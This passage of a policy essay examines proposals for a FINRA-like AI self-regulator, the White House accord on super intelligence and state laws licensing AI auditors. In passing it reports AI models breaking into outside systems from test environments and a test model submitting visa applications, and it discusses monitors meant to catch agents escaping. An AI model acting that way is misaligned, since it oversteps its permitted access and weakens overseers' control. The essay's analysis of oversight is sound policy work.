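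The independent governors may still have ties to AI developers. FINRA counts a governor as independent if they have no material business relationship with an industry member. Many AI researchers have consulted for a developer, owned its shares or used its free computing credits, so a strict version of this test would exclude many of the best-qualified candidates. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) also warn of "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest and the board's priorities shift as a result.

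### Who decides which companies count

Hassabis would let the organization choose the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models. Thomas and Hoefer both object to giving members this power, since existing companies could use it against newcomers. These companies could set the threshold low, so that a small rival would have to pay for the same tests as Google, or high enough to exclude some of their own models.

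Thomas doubts that the cost of compliance would keep anyone out, because a company that spends billions on computing power can afford some testing. That is true of today's developers but will be less true as training gets cheaper and smaller companies reach 10^26 operations. It is therefore better for the supervising agency to set the threshold, and little would be lost, since the organization could still offer advice.

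Open-weight models pose a similar conflict of interest. Companies that sell access to closed models lose customers when a rival publishes comparable weights for free, so they could gain commercially from strict rules on open weights. Hassabis would give open-source developers a place on the board. Thomas would instead move responsibility for open models from the organization to the supervising agency, which would keep a register of those that had passed publicly funded tests. A company could deploy an open model only if it was registered, and would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards.

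Thomas would bar American cloud companies and resellers from offering any version of a closed foreign model that the organization had not certified. Foreign developers would have no vote, partly because their staff couldn't get the security clearances that sensitive tests require. He admits that a determined individual could still reach a foreign model. Kahn points out that a model a government builds for its own military would also escape certification, because nobody would need permission to sell it in the United States.

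### Who pays the testers, and what they would know

People often cite credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning about industry funding. Banks paid the agencies to rate the banks' securities, and many top-rated securities later collapsed. Nguyen and colleagues call this the closest comparison to AI companies paying for their own evaluators.

The comparison fits Google's plan better than it fits a single compulsory organization. Under Google's plan, a developer could switch auditors, just as a bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its business to another. But a monopoly can still be lenient. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, said that some large brokerages find an occasional fine cheaper than obeying the rules. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labeled no high-risk firms "restricted" in the first year it could do so, although SLCG's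 analysis identified at least 13 that qualified. Both examples come from Kahn.

Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work by funding source. Only non-industry money would fund the definitions of "safe" and "tested." Companies would fund shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Bodies with a record of serving the public, such as RAND for national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights, would handle the tests. Each agreement would tie a company's funding to access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that the company couldn't quietly withdraw either.

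The proposal addresses conflicts of interest more directly than adding independent governors does. Its weak point is the neutral funding, because it doesn't identify a donor or agency that would pay every year. But writing definitions is cheap compared with running tests, so a modest public grant might be enough.

Unlike FINRA, an organization with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, and its findings could be dangerous to publish. Nguyen and colleagues want disclosure rules set before the first classified result. Ratings would be public, developers would receive confidential findings, and people with clearance would see classified details. The researchers expect secrecy to spread if nobody sets these limits early. The public might then learn only that a model had passed, with no way to judge the test.

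### Which risks, and whose standards

Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, a Tech Policy Press commentary, objects to the scope of Google's proposal. Google would have a special regulator handle weapons and cyberattacks and leave everyday AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, mostly to existing law. Gondwe argues that existing law misses everyday harms because they often build up through many small decisions, none clearly illegal. He also objects that Google wants the board to balance safety against "speed to market in a global race", which could make a cautious decision look unpatriotic.

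Thomas defends the narrow scope, which has advantages. People who know how to test whether a model can help with pathogens are not especially qualified to judge hiring software. Gondwe's point about speed is harder to answer, because the companies' representatives can be expected to argue for a fast release, so the board as a whole doesn't need a duty to do so. Gondwe asks for a public-interest majority on the board, legally required funding, limits on staff moving between the companies and the organization, and public summaries of audits. Thomas's July design meets the first two requests.

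Google hopes that other countries will accept the organization's approvals without repeating the tests. In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier suggests that foreign governments may accept an independent body's evaluations more readily than the US government's. Nguyen and colleagues expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body, and would reserve board seats for allied governments. Europe has little reason to accept American approvals if the US doesn't recognize European ones, because the EU's AI Office can already demand its own access to models. Thomas reads Google's white paper as proposing that each country test its own companies' models and recognize the others' approvals. That would be more balanced, but it works only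 if the other countries have competent testers.

Some critics reject self-regulation as the main solution, however carefully designed. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, a Roosevelt Institute article, Steele (2026) accepts such organizations only as one part of AI regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other groups behind the September letter to senators wrote that technology companies "cannot be allowed to set their own rules". Even if the agency had to approve every FARO rule, whoever wrote the first draft would decide what the agency has to argue about, and in most of these designs that would be an organization the companies help to govern.

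None of the three designs limits lobbying by the organization itself, so a FARO could campaign for more power, as FINRA has, unless Congress restricted its spending. The member companies could also keep lobbying the supervising agency and Congress over the rules they were helping to write.

### What could start without Congress

The main legal obstacle to starting early is antitrust law, which *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats as the central limit on private self-regulation. Government supervision can remove much of this obstacle. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone connections to a Texas dealer without giving a reason. The Supreme Court upheld the dealer's antitrust claim, partly because the SEC had no power to review the order. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court exempted the exchange's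 fixed commissions, an obvious form of price-fixing, from antitrust law because the SEC supervised them.

Thomas suggests that the president could provide some protection now through the Defense Production Act of 1950. Section 708 lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors when the country's defense needs them. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose. A company sued under antitrust law for carrying out such an agreement can use the agreement as a defense, as long as it stayed within the terms. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this section in 2020 to let makers and distributors of medical supplies work together during the pandemic.

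Under a similar agreement, AI developers could form the organization, write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI for approval. Federal agencies could then buy only from companies that followed the guidelines. The agreement might also cover a joint delay of a dangerous model, which the Frontier Model Forum's members can't safely arrange. Hassabis wants his standards body to be able to coordinate such a slowdown. The attorney general would have to accept that the delay served national defense. That would be easier to show if the reason for the delay were a model that can break into power grids than if it were a general worry about racing.

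An agreement like this binds only the companies that sign it. Neither the president nor the SEC could use existing law to make every developer join, collect a levy on computing power, or give a private body the power to fine a company or block its models. The SEC's power to register self-regulatory organizations covers the securities business, so Bessent's plan to put the SEC in charge would still need a new statute. The organization could test a company that hadn't signed only if that company agreed.

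Hoefer thinks the government should start this way anyway, and points out in the Washington Examiner that Congress didn't generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organization until 1983, 44 years after FINRA's predecessor was founded. Thomas expects companies that join early to shape norms that later become law, which is a good reason for them to take part and for outsiders to want seats from the beginning.

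If Congress makes membership compulsory, Hoefer proposes that the law expire after five years unless Congress renews it. This would force the organization to show results, but it would also let a company that disliked its rules wait for them to lapse. A safer law would require Congress to review the organization after five years but would keep the rules in force unless Congress votes to change them.

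## The White House accord and licensed independent verifiers

About a month after the draft order for a FINRA-like regulator stalled, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement dated September 29, 2026. Each company promises to check its own safety controls and to have an outside auditor check them too. The accord carries no penalties. Several states have passed laws on independent verification organizations, which are private expert bodies that a government licenses to assess AI systems. Both arrangements rely on auditors, who need criteria to audit against.

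### What the companies signed

The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. The text is two pages long, including the signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four "layers of controls and audits":

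- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (how well its behavior matches what its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team that makes sure these controls operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls operate as intended.
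- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and auditors and oversees the fixes.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Trump compared the accord to a constitution (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). He also called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

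Banks organize their risk controls in much the same way. AI companies have been weak at internal auditing, so the six signatories will close a gap if they keep their promises. The clause on hacking responds to past incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into outside systems from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

### The task force and its deadlines

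On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, it adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027.

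Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run the working group on the accord. Another vice chair, the defense official Emil Michael, is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. After that case, the task force's leaders told companies that late notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated". But they discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). To enforce the warning, the administration would probably have to use existing powers, such as the export controls it placed on Anthropic's models in June.

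The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, the task force and the companies agreed on these:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
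| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Each company will therefore hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards the auditor will check. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company that misses a date faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

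A company could still face legal action for lying about the accord. The FTC can sue companies that mislead consumers, and it has sued some that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programs. If a signatory advertised its compliance while ignoring its auditor's findings, the FTC or a state attorney general might bring a similar case. Such a case would punish only the false claim, so a company that openly withdrew from the accord would not face one.

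### Who decides what the auditors check

The six companies will write the control standards themselves. The White House called these standards "minimum internal standards for internal controls", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. None of the dated commitments requires the companies to adopt the same standards or to get a government agency's approval.

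If the companies do write shared standards, they will face the same antitrust limits as the Frontier Model Forum. Trump's signature doesn't exempt them, because only Congress can do that. Ferguson's FTC is unlikely to object to meetings that the White House encouraged, but states and private plaintiffs could sue if the companies agreed to hold back models.

Each company also hires its own auditor, so it will ordinarily choose and pay the auditor. The auditor assesses whether the controls operate "as intended", a standard the company sets for itself. Suppose Company A designs a monitor to catch 60% of its agents' attempts to enter outside systems, and Company B designs one to catch 95%. If the auditors measure 62% at Company A and 90% at Company B, Company A passes and Company B fails, although Company B's monitor is much better.

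The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor. She runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but her reading of the text is right. An evaluator that helped design a company's controls could also audit them without breaking the accord.

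In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic then engaged the consulting firm Accenture. Since late 2025, Accenture has had a business group that helps its corporate clients adopt Anthropic's models, so it has a commercial interest in the models' success.

### How much an audit can establish

When a company announces that it has hired an auditor, outsiders don't learn how much the auditor could see. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper with contributors from METR, GovAI, universities and testing companies, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear.

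At the lower levels, the auditor relies mostly on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. Level 2 is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's own statements, and an assessment of the company as a whole. At level 4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet, and the contributors want companies and governments to fund research toward them.

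The accord doesn't specify a level, so a company could comply by getting an audit at level 1 or below. It could also limit the audit to its own controls. The paper would have auditors compare a company's practices with regulations and industry best practice as well, which would reveal Company A's weak target in the example above.

The contributors also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, so a company with a yearly audit might release five or six models between reports. Auditors could partly solve the problem by monitoring models continuously and reviewing slow-moving matters, such as who can delay a release, once a year. But Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating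 them, and more frequent audits won't help if the tests are out of date.

### Licensed verifiers and California's SB 813

Under the accord, anyone can call themselves an auditor. Supporters of independent verification organizations want a government to license the verifiers. In 2019, Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed a version of this idea called "regulatory markets". In their model, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, which compete to find good ways of achieving them. Each company must buy the services of a licensed regulator. The nonprofit Fathom has since campaigned in state legislatures for independent verification organizations.

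State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813 in 2025. An early version of the bill would have had the state's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. A certified developer would have had an advantage in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, uses a different structure, which Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. The state's Government Operations Agency now designates the verifiers, and applicants must show expertise, independence and documented methods. Verifiers that want the designation must obtain it by 2028. The law doesn't require any developer to use them. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

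Other states have chosen different designs:

| Bill | Status | Who approves verifiers | What verifiers check | Must developers take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Mainly models, using documented methods | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five in a pilot | AI systems, against risk standards set by the state | No |
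| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | No designated agency, but auditors must be competent and financially independent | Catastrophic risks | Yes, large frontier developers, every year from 2028 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Attorney general | Risks that the verifier chooses | No |

Virginia has commissioned a study of whether independent verifiers would be useful. No enacted law both licenses verifiers and requires developers to use them. Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors, while California and Connecticut license verifiers but do not require developers to use them. The federal FRONTIER Act would do both for the largest developers.

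Where verification is voluntary, developers need a reason to pay for it. In Connecticut, a verified company can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, so a company that is sued could presumably cite its verification as evidence that it had taken care. In California, the demand may have to come from customers, insurers and government buyers. They may well ask for verification, since a hospital buying an AI system, for example, can't inspect the developer's safeguards itself.

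Legal protection is a stronger incentive, but it is risky. If a verifier was too lenient, an injured person would have a harder time winning compensation, and the developer would have less reason to do more than the verifier asked. Connecticut reduces this danger by setting the risk standards itself. Ohio's bill would rely more on the verifiers' judgment, because each would choose which risks to assess.

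### What accounting learned about paid auditors

The Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). The comparison is useful because financial auditors have always depended on fees from the companies they audit, and their industry tried self-regulation before Congress intervened.

Since the 1930s, companies that sell shares to the American public have needed an independent auditor. Until 2002, the profession largely supervised itself. Its association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, wrote the auditing standards. Large firms reviewed one another's quality controls every three years, and no large firm ever failed.

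In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. A tough audit could have cost Andersen both fees. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after years of misleading accounts, and about a month later Andersen passed a review by Deloitte.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers audit firms, writes auditing standards that the SEC must approve, inspects the firms' work and can fine or bar them. It inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The act also bans auditors from selling many consulting services to companies they audit and requires lead audit partners to rotate off after five years.

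Congress still let each company choose and pay its auditor, though the act moved those decisions from executives to a committee of independent directors. The AI accord also calls for an independent board committee, but this committee only has to oversee the work and receive reports, so executives can still choose the auditor.

The reforms appear to have helped. Serious corrections to published accounts have become much rarer since the mid-2000s, although the act's requirement that executives personally certify the accounts probably contributed too. But in 46% of the audits the PCAOB inspected in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion. It deliberately picks riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is presumably lower. The inspectors can also fail. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to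 inspect, partly by hiring its staff, and improved the paperwork in advance. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve its standards. Neither the accord nor California's SB 813 creates a body with the PCAOB's full range of powers, though California's agency will control the designation of verifiers.

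### Taking the choice away from the company

Kalkar and colleagues would go further than Sarbanes-Oxley. The compulsory fee that the PCAOB collects from public companies pays for the overseer but not for the audits. In their design, developers would pay into a compulsory fund that also pays the evaluators, and the fund's administrator would choose an evaluator for each job. A developer could object to a choice over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but couldn't pick a replacement.

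They also propose separating the main tasks. Legislators would decide which uses of AI need verification, and standards bodies would write the criteria. Verifiers would test the systems and report their findings, while regulators, courts and insurers would decide how to respond. A separate oversight body would license the verifiers, inspect samples of their work and withdraw licenses for serious failures.

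Several of their rules deal with ways in which a developer could influence the result:

- The verifier records its plan before testing begins and must justify later changes.
- An arbitration authority makes binding decisions about disputed access. If information is still missing, the verifier can report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company can't pass by withholding documents.
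- Payment depends on completing stages of the work. A verifier earns nothing extra for a favorable report or for finding more failures.
- Verifiers can't sell advice to the companies they evaluate, and evaluators who own shares in a company, or whose close relatives do, can't work on its evaluation.

The best evidence for assigned auditors comes from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with 473 factories. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories in this group cut their pollution.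 The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much assigning the auditors mattered on its own.

Kalkar and colleagues' design has practical problems. They acknowledge that most of the bodies in it don't exist yet. The pool of qualified evaluators is small, and many of them share a professional circle with the developers' employees, which no payment system would change. Bidding, assignment and arbitration would also take time, and a developer that releases a model every two months would press for shortcuts. Kalkar and colleagues work for organizations active in AI evaluation, a field that would become much larger if companies had to fund it.

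They also want verifiers to examine everyday uses of AI, reasoning that the same model might need verification when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. That is sensible for hiring software. But if legislators made one scheme responsible for both everyday uses and the most dangerous models too early, demand for routine evaluations could draw scarce staff away from testing those models.

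The accord's signatories could adopt part of this design now by putting their audit budgets into a shared trust whose managers choose the auditors. Meta set up an irrevocable trust, initially worth $130 million over six years, for the Oversight Board that reviews its content decisions. The trust makes it hard for Meta to punish the board for an unwelcome ruling, but the board still depends on Meta for later payments.

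### Do verifiers need someone else to write the norms?

The auditors in Gujarat had a legal pollution limit to compare with their readings. Financial auditors have rules on what accounts must show, set by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a separate body from the PCAOB. Frontier AI auditors have no equivalent standard, and without one even a perfectly independent auditor can't tell a company whether it is safe enough.

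Verifiers can do some useful work without an outside norm. They can check whether a company ran the tests it described, whether it gave its safety team the access it claimed, and whether an employee could copy a model's weights unnoticed. These checks require companies to keep records as they work. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that without records made at the time and truly independent verification, oversight begins too late. Such checks would be a big improvement on the present, when outsiders mostly rely on what companies choose to publish.

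Clark and Hadfield's proposal for regulatory markets is the main argument that verifiers can also write the detailed rules. Companies would choose among competing verifiers, and the government would remove verifiers whose clients did badly. This could work for common harms, since a regulator could soon see which verifier's clients had more accidents. Catastrophes are too rare for this comparison. A strict verifier and a careless one might both go ten years without a catastrophe, and the careless verifier would attract more clients, as lenient credit-rating agencies did before 2008.

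For catastrophic risks, someone therefore has to set criteria that a verifier can measure in advance, such as how often a monitor must catch an agent trying to escape, or how long safeguards must hold against expert attackers. Choosing those numbers is a political decision, so it shouldn't fall to firms that compete for developers' business. Kalkar and colleagues agree that verifiers shouldn't decide which risks justify government action. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, would also pair auditing with independent standard-setting, though he wants to keep both away from a regulator the White House controls.

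Norm-setters also need verifiers, because nobody yet knows which detection rate is achievable or which safeguards fail most often, and auditors working inside several companies would be among the first to find out. If four auditors reported that the same kind of monitor missed the same attack, a standards body could act on it. Kalkar and colleagues propose sharing such findings without identifying the companies, and the criteria could get stricter as the methods improved. The accord has no such channel, since the auditors report to each company's board.

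The auditors could start with the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all signed. The code wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable, because each developer sets its own risk tiers, but it would let outsiders compare the four companies' audits. Meta and Nvidia could ask their auditors to use it without signing. The companies could also publish the control standards they promised for January 31, so that anyone could see how much they intend to demand of themselves.
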